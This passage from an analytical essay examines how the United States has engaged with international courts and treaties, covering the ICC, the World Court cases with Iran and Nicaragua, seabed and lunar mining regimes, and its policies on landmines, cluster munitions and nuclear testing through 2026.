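American officials paused sharing evidence about Russians with the ICC in November 2024, after the court issued warrants for Netanyahu and his former defense minister, and resumed in late December, according to The Nightly's *Trump Administration sweeps initiatives tracking Russian atrocities in Ukraine under the rug*. Israel, like Russia, has not joined the court. In Israel's case, the United States can also argue that Palestine is not a state and so could not give the court authority. That argument might justify opposing the warrants, but it does not explain why the government stopped sending evidence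 about Russians.

The second Trump administration then ended much of the American work on Russian crimes. In March 2025 it announced that it would withdraw from a European center that was preparing cases against Russian leaders for the crime of aggression. The United States had been the only country outside Europe to send a senior prosecutor, according to the New York Times' *U.S. to Withdraw From Group Investigating Responsibility for Ukraine Invasion* (2025). The administration also cut back a Justice Department team that helped Ukrainian prosecutors, and in April it dismissed the team's coordinator, The Kyiv Independent reports. The State Department stopped funding a Yale University laboratory that was tracking deported children, according to the Washington Examiner's *US recedes on war crimes tracking in Ukraine to end the war*.

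The administration said it needed the resources elsewhere. D'Alessandro, in a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, links these cuts to the administration's turn toward negotiating an end to the war. Objections to the ICC cannot explain them, since the ICC has no power to try Russians for aggression and the Justice Department team mainly supported Ukraine's own courts. Trump did not need Congress to approve the cuts, because the 2022 law allowed the government to help the ICC but did not require it to.

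### Suing and being sued at the World Court

The American record at the International Court of Justice, or World Court, also tests the consent defense. In November 1979, Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, and Iran's new revolutionary government endorsed the seizure. The United States sued Iran within the month. It relied on a 1955 Treaty of Amity between the two countries and on two protocols to the Vienna conventions on diplomatic and consular relations, which let members sue each other over those conventions.

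Iran refused to appear, but the court held it to agreements that the shah's government had made before the revolution. In May 1980 the judges ruled that Iran had to free the hostages and pay compensation. Iran held the hostages until January 1981, when the two governments reached a settlement through Algeria. The American case depended on the principle that a government cannot take back its consent once another state has sued.

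The Reagan administration contested the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction when Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984. In its 1946 declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, the United States had promised six months' notice before ending its acceptance. But three days before Nicaragua filed, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that disputes with Central American countries were excluded immediately. American lawyers also argued that Nicaragua had never properly completed its own acceptance. Five of the sixteen judges found that the two countries' declarations gave the court no jurisdiction, but fourteen found some jurisdiction under a 1956 commercial treaty between the countries.

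The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985 and gave notice that October that it was ending its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In June 1986 the judges ruled that it had broken customary international law by arming the rebels and mining Nicaraguan waters. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after voters had replaced the government that brought the case. The principle of consent counts against the United States here, because it had agreed to be sued and tried to change the terms when a lawsuit was coming.

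The old declaration had already undermined a case that the United States brought. The declaration excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States", and a country that the United States sued could claim the same right. The United States sued Bulgaria for shooting down an Israeli airliner with Americans aboard in 1955. Bulgaria declared the matter domestic, and the United States dropped the case in 1960.

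Ending the general acceptance was lawful, and France had done the same in 1974 after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests. The United States continued to use the court where a treaty allowed it. In 1987 it sued Italy over the seizure of an American-owned factory, and accepted defeat two years later. This part of the record fits a consistently applied rule that international courts may judge only states that have consented.

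American governments have since withdrawn that consent under several treaties. In 2005, after losing the *Avena* case over Mexican prisoners, the Bush administration left the consular protocol. Iran later sued under the Treaty of Amity, and on October 3, 2018, the World Court ordered the United States to ease sanctions that affected food, medicine and aircraft safety in Iran. The Trump administration announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. It also left the diplomatic protocol, which Palestine had just used to challenge the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem.

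International law allowed all three withdrawals. By withdrawing, the United States left every treaty on which the court had based its jurisdiction in the hostage case and can no longer sue under any of them if another government seizes its diplomats.

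## Rules for the seabed and the Moon

The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, yet its navy follows most of the convention and expects other navies to do the same. This fits Koh's claim that the country often obeys treaties it has not ratified. A harder test of that claim is whether the country obeys such a treaty when it limits access to something the country wants, which on the deep seabed now means nickel, cobalt and other metals.

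The obstacle is the common heritage of mankind, the principle that resources beyond national borders belong to all and that countries should manage them jointly. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed it for the seabed in 1967. President Nixon used the phrase in 1970 when he called for a seabed treaty, and that December the United States voted for a General Assembly declaration endorsing the principle. But governments disagreed about what it required. Many developing countries thought it barred mining until an international body could control the business and share the profits, while American officials thought companies could start in the meantime. Governments later had the same disagreement about the Moon.

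### What Reagan rejected

The metals lie on the ocean floor in potato-sized lumps called nodules, many of them in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In 1980 Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine there. Congress meant the act as a stopgap until diplomats finished the convention, as Alberts and Alegría explain in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*.

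Negotiators finished the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. It lets each coastal state claim a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and control the fish and minerals out to 200. It also protects the passage of foreign ships, including warships. President Reagan publicly objected to little of this, but he refused to sign because of Part XI, which covers the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and created the International Seabed Authority to control mining there.

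Under the original Part XI, a company had to survey enough seabed for two mines and give half of it to the Authority. The Authority could keep that half for its own mining business, the Enterprise, or pass it to a developing country. The company might also have to sell its technology to the Enterprise, which rich governments would help finance. The Authority would limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

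Most of Reagan's complaints were about business, but he also objected to how the rules could change. After mining had gone on for some years, three-quarters of the members could amend Part XI, and the amendments would bind the rest. The United States could thus have come under new obligations that the Senate had never approved.

In March 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the convention's provisions on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea. He treated these provisions as customary international law. The United States would respect other countries' rights off their coasts if they respected American rights. The same day he claimed a 200-mile zone for the United States and said that any nation was free to mine the deep seabed.

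Other governments complained that Reagan was taking half of a bargain. During the negotiations, developing countries had accepted navigation rights that the great naval powers wanted, and had expected a share in seabed mining in return. The complaint is politically fair but legally weaker, because a rule can become customary law regardless of what states traded to get it written down.

### The Senate and the revised treaty

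By the early 1990s most industrial countries were still outside the convention, metal prices were low and nobody was mining. Governments therefore negotiated an agreement in 1994 that rewrote Part XI. It removed the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology, the duty to finance the Enterprise, and the power to impose amendments in the way Reagan had feared. It let groups of members with a large stake in mining, such as the main consumers of the metals, block decisions in the Authority's 36-member Council. It also guaranteed a Council seat to the country with the largest economy when the convention took effect, the United States.

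The Council seat is still available to the United States. In July 2026 Italy won election to the Council on the understanding that it would step aside if the United States joined, according to the *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks.

The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee from 1995 to 2001, blocked the treaty. The committee approved it 19 to 0 in 2004 and 17 to 4 in 2007, but Senate leaders never brought it to the floor. In 2012 the committee's chairman, John Kerry, tried again, and six four-star generals and admirals testified for the treaty on a single day. That July, Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte brought the number of declared opponents in the Senate to 34, just enough to defeat the treaty, and Kerry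 never called a vote.

The opponents had new objections, including one to Article 82, under which a country that drills for oil or gas on its continental shelf beyond 200 miles must eventually pay the Authority up to 7% of the value of production, for distribution to other members. Donald Rumsfeld, whom Reagan had sent abroad in 1982 to argue against the convention, told senators that such payments set a dangerous precedent. Portman and Ayotte doubted that the United States would do as well before international tribunals as it could through its own negotiations.

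Reagan's former colleagues disagreed about what he would have wanted. George Shultz, his secretary of state, thought the 1994 agreement had answered the objections. Other former officials cited Reagan's diary, where he wrote that he would not sign even without the mining provisions. Other governments had met nearly all of his public demands, but the United States still stayed out.

Bradford and Posner would expect a great power to reject a treaty that reflects other powers' values, but this treaty had changed to suit American values, and the Pentagon wanted it. Moravcsik's explanation, which points to a conservative minority, fits the outcome better. Joining would not have exposed the navy to much outside judgment either. The convention lets members exclude military activities from its courts, and the committee's 2007 draft reserved to the United States the right to decide which activities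 were military. The old American declaration at the World Court contained a similar reservation for domestic matters.

### Following the convention from outside

American ships regularly sail through waters that other governments, including allies, have closed to them in breach of the convention. The United States accepts the same rules when they help a rival. In 2015 five Chinese naval vessels passed within 12 miles of Alaska's Aleutian Islands while President Obama was visiting the state, and the Pentagon said they had acted lawfully. The United States gives up little by accepting such passages, since the navy with the most ships abroad gains the most from free passage.

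Tuna was a better test of whether the United States would accept a rule that cost it money. American boats fished for tuna off Latin America and the Pacific islands, so in 1983 the United States refused to recognize other countries' control over tuna within 200 miles of their coasts. Island governments seized some of the boats, and Kiribati sold fishing rights to the Soviet Union. In 1987 the United States signed a treaty to pay Pacific island states for access, and in 1990 Congress gave up the exception for tuna. The United States accepted the rule after small countries had made refusal more damaging, which fits Krisch's view that rivalry makes a dominant state careful.

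The United States gains more than it loses from the rules on the continental shelf. Article 76 lets a country claim seabed minerals beyond 200 miles if its shelf extends that far under a geological formula. In December 2023 the State Department used the formula to claim about a million square kilometers, roughly twice the area of California. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, American officials told the Authority's members in July 2026 that the claim followed the convention's rules and respected existing boundaries with Russia. Russia rejected the claim because the United States had made it alone, without following the convention's procedures.

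Members of the convention submit such claims to a scientific commission and owe the Article 82 payments on what they extract there. The United States has so far claimed the shelf without going through the commission, and as a non-member it does not accept the duty to make the payments. It obeys rules of a convention it has not joined, but it also takes the benefits of some of them without the attached duties.

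### Licenses under American law

On April 24, 2025, President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licensing under the 1980 act, including for seabed that belongs to no country. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days through a new American subsidiary. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 NOAA began to accept one application for both exploration and mining. The next day the subsidiary applied to mine 65,000 square kilometers of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, up from 25,000 in its first application. The Metals Company's announcement, *TMC USA Files First Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application* (2026), estimates that the area holds 619 million tonnes of nodules.

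By early December 2026, NOAA had issued no new exploration license and no permit to mine in international waters. The only licenses in force were two from 1984, which Lockheed Martin holds. In May 2026 NOAA certified an application by The Metals Company to explore a separate area of 122,000 square kilometers. Certification means only that NOAA finds the company and its plans adequate, although Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) calls it a license in its headline. The agency must still study environmental effects and take public comments before it decides whether to issue one.

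NOAA expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify the company's mining application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Erik Noble, a senior NOAA official, promised a first mining permit within a year at an industry conference in Japan, according to Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. Conservation groups have sued over the May certification under American law, which is also the basis of the lawsuits over the ICC sanctions. They accuse NOAA of withholding documents that the 1980 act requires it to publish, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

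The administration has gone further in waters that the United States controls. It awarded its first exploration leases there in November 2026, after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). These leases raise environmental objections but do not challenge the common heritage principle, because the convention also gives coastal states the minerals off their shores.

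Alberts and Alegría found that companies had sought or held American rights to about half as much seabed in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone as the International Seabed Authority had already assigned there. Some of the applications overlap with areas the Authority has contracted out or reserved for developing countries. Alberts and Alegría know of no other country that independently accepts applications to mine in international waters.

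### How the Seabed Authority replied

The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned in March 2025 that unilateral mining would violate international law. The Authority cannot punish the United States, but it has power over companies that hold its contracts. Two of these, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, belong to The Metals Company. Greenpeace told the Authority's members that data the two companies had gathered under those contracts had supported the American applications.

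In July 2025 the Authority's Council ordered an inquiry into whether its contractors were breaking their obligations. The two companies sued before a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the convention's court in Hamburg, complaining that the Authority had singled them out without explaining why. On July 18, 2026, the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to give them information about the inquiry, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes that the orders do not decide whether the companies broke any rules.

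The Metals Company was thus using the treaty's court to protect its rights under the treaty while its American subsidiary sought rights outside it. Later that month the Council extended an exploration contract held by one of the company's subsidiaries. Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) called the extension a reward.

Carvalho's office also suggested that the members ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion. The first question her staff drafted was whether the ban on appropriating the seabed had become customary law, and so might bind countries outside the convention. Carvalho had already told the United States that mining would be illegal, a claim that depended on the answer being yes. Russia and China supported a request. Australia, Canada and others called it premature, and the members agreed only to keep working on the questions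 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 30 July 2026*, 2026).

American officials told the members that Part XI is "contractual in character", so it binds only states that joined. They regard mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, that anyone may exercise with reasonable regard for others. They can also argue that a custom does not bind a state that consistently objected while the custom was forming, and the United States has claimed the right to mine since 1980.

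The United States has not consistently objected to the common heritage principle, though. It voted for the 1970 declaration of the principle and signed the 1994 agreement, which reaffirms it. It has never ratified that agreement, but critics can argue that by signing, it took on the interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

The American position is strongest against the Authority's fees and procedures, since a country that stays out of an organization is not normally bound by its rules. But it does not give miners the exclusive rights they need, because if mining is a freedom open to all, an American license cannot stop a Chinese company from working the same site. Lockheed Martin supported ratification in 2012 for this reason, and in 2013 its British subsidiary obtained an exploration contract from the Authority with Britain's sponsorship.

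Reagan had left seabed mining out of the rules he accepted, so Trump's order did not break an American promise. For decades the United States respected the Authority's control in practice and gave up almost nothing by doing so, because seabed mining was unprofitable. Once the government wanted the metals for national security, it acted on the legal claim it had preserved.

### The treaty that failed on the Moon

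Two treaties deal with the Moon's resources. The United States ratified the first, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, after the Senate approved it by 88 votes to none. Article II bans "national appropriation" of the Moon by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, "or by any other means". The treaty also leaves all states free to explore and use outer space, and it does not mention mining.

Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and says that nobody can own the resources while they are still in place. Members promise to set up an international system to govern mining when mining is about to become feasible. The system must share the benefits fairly, with special regard for developing countries and for those that contributed to the exploration.

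American diplomats helped negotiate the Moon Agreement, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote. American opposition came from the L5 Society, a small group that wanted people to live in space colonies. It hired Leigh Ratiner, a lawyer who had worked on the law of the sea negotiations, to lobby against the agreement. Opponents argued that nobody would invest in space if a future authority could take a share of the proceeds, and that the agreement might in effect ban mining until that authority existed. The State Department replied that the agreement contained no such ban. But the Foreign Relations Committee's chairman, Frank Church, and its senior Republican, Jacob Javits, wrote to the secretary of state to oppose it, and President Carter left office without signing it.

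Like the United States, most countries have stayed out of the Moon Agreement. It had 17 members after Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, and neither Russia nor China has ever joined.

In 2015 Congress passed and President Obama signed a law that lets Americans own, use and sell the resources they extract from the Moon or an asteroid, as long as they respect the country's international obligations. The law disclaims any American sovereignty over the Moon, as the 1980 act does for the seabed. In April 2020 President Trump issued an order rejecting the Moon Agreement and telling the secretary of state to object if anyone treated it as customary law. He also denied that outer space is a "global commons".

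In October 2020, eight countries signed the Artemis Accords, principles that NASA and the State Department had drafted for cooperation on the Moon. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under the Outer Space Treaty. They also agree to announce "safety zones" around their operations so that others can avoid interfering with them. The Accords are a political declaration, so the president did not need to send them to the Senate. By the end of 2025, more than 55 countries had signed.

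### Is extraction appropriation?

Supporters of space mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches even though nobody owns the water. They argue that Article II forbids a country to claim part of the Moon but does not forbid it to take material from there. The United States brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil in the Apollo program and treats them as its property. The Soviet Union did the same with its samples, some of which later went to private buyers at an auction in New York. Supporters add that governments would hardly have needed to negotiate Article 11 if the earlier treaty had already settled the matter.

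Critics reply that "by any other means" is broad language, and that collecting a few rocks for science sets no precedent for an industry. They also find the fishing comparison misleading, because fish move and reproduce, while the ice near the Moon's south pole lies in a limited number of places and is not replenished. A company that digs up a deposit uses up that part of the Moon, and a safety zone could keep others away while it does so. Critics also ask how Congress can grant citizens title to something the United States does not own.

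The last objection is not decisive, since governments routinely recognize a fisherman's title to fish they never owned. The concern about exclusion is more serious. A company could take ice and leave its neighbors free to do the same, but if it occupied the only good site for decades, that would look much like the occupation that Article II forbids. In 2015 the board of the International Institute of Space Law, a scholarly association, called the American law a possible interpretation of the treaty. The treaty's text supports little more than that, so much will depend on later practice.

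### How a statute can replace a treaty

The United States has been trying to create that practice. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, followed by the United Arab Emirates and Japan. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, at prices from $1 to $15,000, mainly to establish that such sales are legal. The first attempts to collect it failed when one lander tipped over and another crashed in 2025. Lawyers interpret a treaty partly by how its members have applied it, so if enough members treat extraction as lawful and few object, the American reading of Article II becomes the normal one without changing the text.

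The Moon Agreement has lost support. Australia is a party to it but was among the first to sign the Accords. Saudi Arabia signed the Accords in 2022 and gave notice in January 2023 that it was leaving the Moon Agreement. Krisch observes that dominant states replace parts of international law with their own domestic law. That describes the Accords well, except that the partners joined by choice and may claim the same rights. Bradford and Posner could call the Accords a rule for everyone that favors the few countries able to reach the Moon.

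The United States tried a similar method on the seabed in the 1980s. Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan passed their own mining laws, and in 1984 they agreed with the United States and two smaller allies not to license overlapping sites. But the allies joined the convention after governments rewrote Part XI. The convention bars its more than 170 parties from recognizing mining rights claimed outside its rules, so the United States cannot easily rebuild that group. Most of the countries it had to persuade in space had no competing obligation.

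Defenders of the American approach call it lawful leadership. The United States consented to neither common heritage regime, and both of its statutes disclaim sovereignty. It acts openly under published rules and leaves other states free to do the same. Waiting for consensus also means delay. The Authority has issued exploration contracts since 2001 but still has no rules for mining, and 46 countries now want a pause or a ban. Defenders can also cite 1994, when American refusal helped produce a better treaty than the one Reagan had rejected.

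This defense works fairly well for the Moon, where the United States interpreted a treaty it had ratified and dozens of governments accepted its interpretation. The defense is weaker for the seabed. Other governments changed the treaty to meet US objections and still hold a Council seat for the United States, but it refused to join. No other country has followed it in licensing mines outside the Authority.

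## Landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear tests

As it long did with seabed mining, the United States has shown restraint over anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear tests without ratifying the treaties that ban them. Koh's claim about compliance without ratification depends on whether this restraint lasts, even in wars where the weapons would be useful.

### What Washington wanted at Oslo

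President Clinton called for eliminating anti-personnel landmines worldwide in 1994. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. Washington preferred the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva because Russia and China belonged to it, but its members could not agree to start talks. In August 1997 the United States therefore announced that it would join the final negotiations on Axworthy's treaty in Oslo, where any change to the draft needed the support of two-thirds of the delegations, as Leklem explains in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*.

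American negotiators first asked for an exception for Korea. Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers only 27 miles from Seoul. He argued that minefields would slow an invasion until reinforcements came, and that they were not part of the humanitarian problem because they lay in marked areas along the border where nobody lived. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, say that the American text avoided naming Korea. It instead exempted countries supporting a UN command that had concluded an armistice, which applied only to Korea.

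The Pentagon also wanted to keep weapons that scatter anti-tank mines and small anti-personnel mines together. The small mines stop enemy soldiers from walking up and clearing a path for their tanks. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (1997), one such system, GATOR, protected the flanks of an American corps in the 1991 Gulf War. The mines blow themselves up after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and if that fails, their batteries run down within 90 days. The White House said that only one of 32,000 tested mines had missed its self-destruct time, by an hour.

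The draft treaty already allowed anti-tank mines with "anti-handling devices", which explode when someone tampers with the mine. Clinton complained that this wording protected other countries' anti-tank mines but not American ones. His negotiators proposed that devices "near" the mine should count too, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. One negotiator told Velin (1997) that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow" (*Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*). The objection was serious because a separate mine lying nearby can kill someone who is merely walking past, whereas a device attached to a mine endangers someone who disturbs it.

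Late in the talks, the Americans dropped the Korean exception and instead proposed letting any country postpone parts of the ban for nine years while it developed substitutes. The Independent reported that negotiators had been discussing a two-year delay. The treaty also gave members ten years to clear mines already in the ground, so The Spokesman-Review calculated that full compliance might have taken 19 years.

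Washington also wanted a right to leave the treaty if attacked. The final text allows withdrawal on six months' notice, but a country at war when the notice expires stays bound until the war ends. The military objection is that an army may discover it needs mines only after an enemy has invaded.

On verification, the United States wanted a stronger treaty than most governments did. It proposed more exchange of information and more fact-finding missions, but most states thought intrusive checks would cost too much.

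The other delegations feared that exceptions would spread. When another government proposed letting states use mines in "exceptional circumstances", Maslen and Herby recall, delegates felt that any such exception would undermine the whole treaty. African states made up about a third of the participants, enough to deny the United States a two-thirds majority, and included some of the most heavily mined countries in the world. Delegates also told Velin that China and Russia would not sign a clear ban however much the text changed to suit Washington. The American delegation withdrew on the last working day because it expected to lose a vote. Ten months later, the United States lost a similar vote in Rome.

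Clinton's case for Korea was reasonable up to a point, since a marked minefield in an empty border zone does not threaten farmers. But the nine-year delay he requested would have ended in 2006, and American governments were still insisting on keeping mines for Korea in 2014 and 2022.

### Landmine policy from Clinton to Trump

Clinton promised to do most of what the treaty required without joining it. The United States would stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006. Both deadlines fell after he left office. In 2004 the Bush administration abandoned the goal of joining. It promised that after 2010 it would give up "persistent" mines, which stay dangerous until cleared or set off, but it kept the option of using self-destructing mines anywhere.

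In 2014 President Obama applied the treaty's rules everywhere except Korea, according to the Stimson Center's *US Announces Important New Landmines Policy*. President Trump canceled that policy in January 2020, and the White House said the policy could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage". President Biden restored most of it in June 2022.

American conduct changed less than these announcements suggest. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the United States used anti-personnel mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It made no new ones and was the world's largest funder of mine clearance. For more than twenty years, then, Koh's account of a country that complies without ratifying fit American conduct on landmines fairly well.

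Biden ended part of this restraint in November 2024, when he approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine although his own policy barred such transfers. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the Ukrainians needed help to slow the Russian advance (Mutalov 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). Twelve days later the administration agreed to a second batch, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. The United States broke no treaty by sending the mines, but Ukraine violated the mine ban, which it had joined, by accepting them. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) describes photos and videos that increasingly indicate new Ukrainian use.

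On December 2, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth canceled the rest of Biden's policy. His memorandum from the Department of War (2025), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, removes all geographic limits on mine use. Regional commanders may authorize mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and tell the secretary afterward. The armed forces will destroy only mines that are unsafe or no longer work. Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days.

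Hegseth kept some limits. American forces still may not use persistent mines, and every mine must destroy itself within 30 days. Under the memorandum, the United States will also follow the Amended Mines Protocol, a weaker 1996 agreement that it has ratified. The protocol does not require all the limits Hegseth kept, so some voluntary restraint survived under a president who wanted fewer limits, though on a weapon for which the army had little use.

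American forces may have used the new freedom within months. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) cites images of GATOR anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March 2026. The Ottawa treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, but GATOR is designed to scatter anti-personnel mines with them. Later that year, the campaign's annual Landmine Monitor listed the United States only as a possible user, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

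### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground like landmines. Norway began negotiations on a ban in 2007. The United States took no part in them and did not attend the Dublin conference where 107 countries adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008. American officials argued that one cluster shell could replace several ordinary ones against troops spread over a wide area.

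The United States still got a clause it needed from the Dublin negotiations because its allies were there. Article 21 lets members' soldiers fight alongside non-member forces that use cluster munitions. NATO governments wanted this clause so they could keep operating with the Americans.

In July 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The United States also promoted a weaker agreement in Geneva, as a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep many newer ones. Its supporters pointed out that it could bind Russia and China, which had stayed out of the Dublin convention. About 50 governments objected that it would give legal approval to weapons that most of them had just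 banned. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed in November 2011.

Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan dropped Gates's limit in November 2017, thirteen months before it was due to take full effect. The Pentagon did not have enough safer replacements, so he decided to keep the old weapons until it did, and he set no new deadline.

In July 2023 Biden began sending cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary ones. The Pentagon said no more than 2.35% of the bomblets would fail to explode. Congress had barred exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%, but another law let the president waive the bar on national security grounds. The statute therefore restrained Biden no more than Gates's policy had restrained Shanahan. Neither the United States nor Ukraine had joined the convention, so neither violated it.

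### Nuclear tests

The moratorium on nuclear tests has lasted much longer, and it began as law. The United States carried out its last test in September 1992. Congress then suspended testing for nine months, allowed a limited number of tests until September 1996, and prohibited them after that date unless another country tested. Clinton conducted none of the permitted tests. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the statutory ban. Since then the moratorium has been presidential policy.

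Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it on October 13, 1999, by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". Approval required 67 votes. Opponents argued that other countries could hide very small explosions and that the United States might have to test its aging warheads. Unlike the law of the sea convention, this treaty lacked even a simple majority, so the two-thirds rule does not explain its defeat.

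George W. Bush opposed the treaty but kept the moratorium, as did every president after him. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, compared with China's 45, and its laboratories now check warheads with simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up in nuclear knowledge. The moratorium fits Goldsmith and Posner's pattern of cooperation because the United States gains when other countries also refrain from testing.

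On October 30, 2025, Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that this department does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy tests them all the time, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would not include a nuclear explosion.

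In February 2026, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that the United States would return to nuclear testing and that Trump would decide when, according to an AFP report carried in *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026). Yeaw ruled out huge explosions in the atmosphere. He also accused China of conducting a small underground test in June 2020, citing data from Kazakhstan. China denied the accusation, and the head of the test ban treaty's monitoring organization said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test.

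In March, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told senators that the government had not decided what a testing program would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions (Reuters, *State Dept*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment, made public in October, that used conventional explosives to imitate a nuclear test muffled by an underground cavity. The experiment was meant to help the United States detect the kind of test it accuses China of hiding.

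The treaty provides for inspections of suspicious sites, which might settle such accusations. But inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China. Washington cites uncertainty about Chinese tests as a reason for testing, but it has rejected the treaty that could reduce that uncertainty.

### Would a treaty have lasted longer?

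A president can drop a predecessor's policy, and Biden departed even from his own policy on landmines. The moratorium on nuclear tests lasted because it protected an American lead, but the United States set aside its limits on cluster munitions and self-destructing mines when commanders, or an ally under attack, wanted the weapons. Such policies are also easy to change. Hegseth reversed the landmine policy with a memorandum, which the public learned about 17 days later from the Washington Post.

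Defenders of American policy can reply that some European countries that joined such bans later left them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so. These governments had accepted a permanent ban in peacetime and gave it up when they feared an invasion, much as American officials at Oslo had said a country might need to.

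The treaty cannot stop a government from leaving if it acts before it is at war. But the five governments had to give notice publicly, explain their reasons and wait six months. Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members answered that the treaty did not allow this and that Ukraine was still bound. They could not say the same to the United States when Biden sent the mines or when Hegseth lifted the limits, because it had never joined. More than 160 countries remain members.

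Members must also destroy their stocks within four years. Poland did so and now wants almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, which its manufacturers could begin producing at the end of 2026 at the earliest. If the Senate had let the United States join in 2006, when Clinton hoped to have replacements ready, the armed forces would have had to destroy their mines by about 2011. A later president could still have left the treaty without asking the Senate, but Biden would have had no American stockpile to supply Ukraine from in 2024.

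## Reservations in human rights treaties

When the United States joins a human rights treaty, it attaches conditions that fit the treaty to existing American law. Critics say that it therefore promises only what it already does. Ratifying a treaty this way can constrain the government less than joining the landmine ban would have. If the United States had joined that ban, Hegseth could not have lifted American limits on landmines with a memorandum alone.

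### Senator Bricker's amendment

These conditions grew out of a fight over segregation. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty, although lower courts had struck down an earlier law as beyond Congress's powers. By the same reasoning, a treaty might give Congress new power over civil rights. In 1950 a California appeals court relied on the UN Charter to strike down a state law that kept Japanese immigrants from owning land. Two years later the state's supreme court rejected that reasoning but still struck down the law on constitutional grounds.

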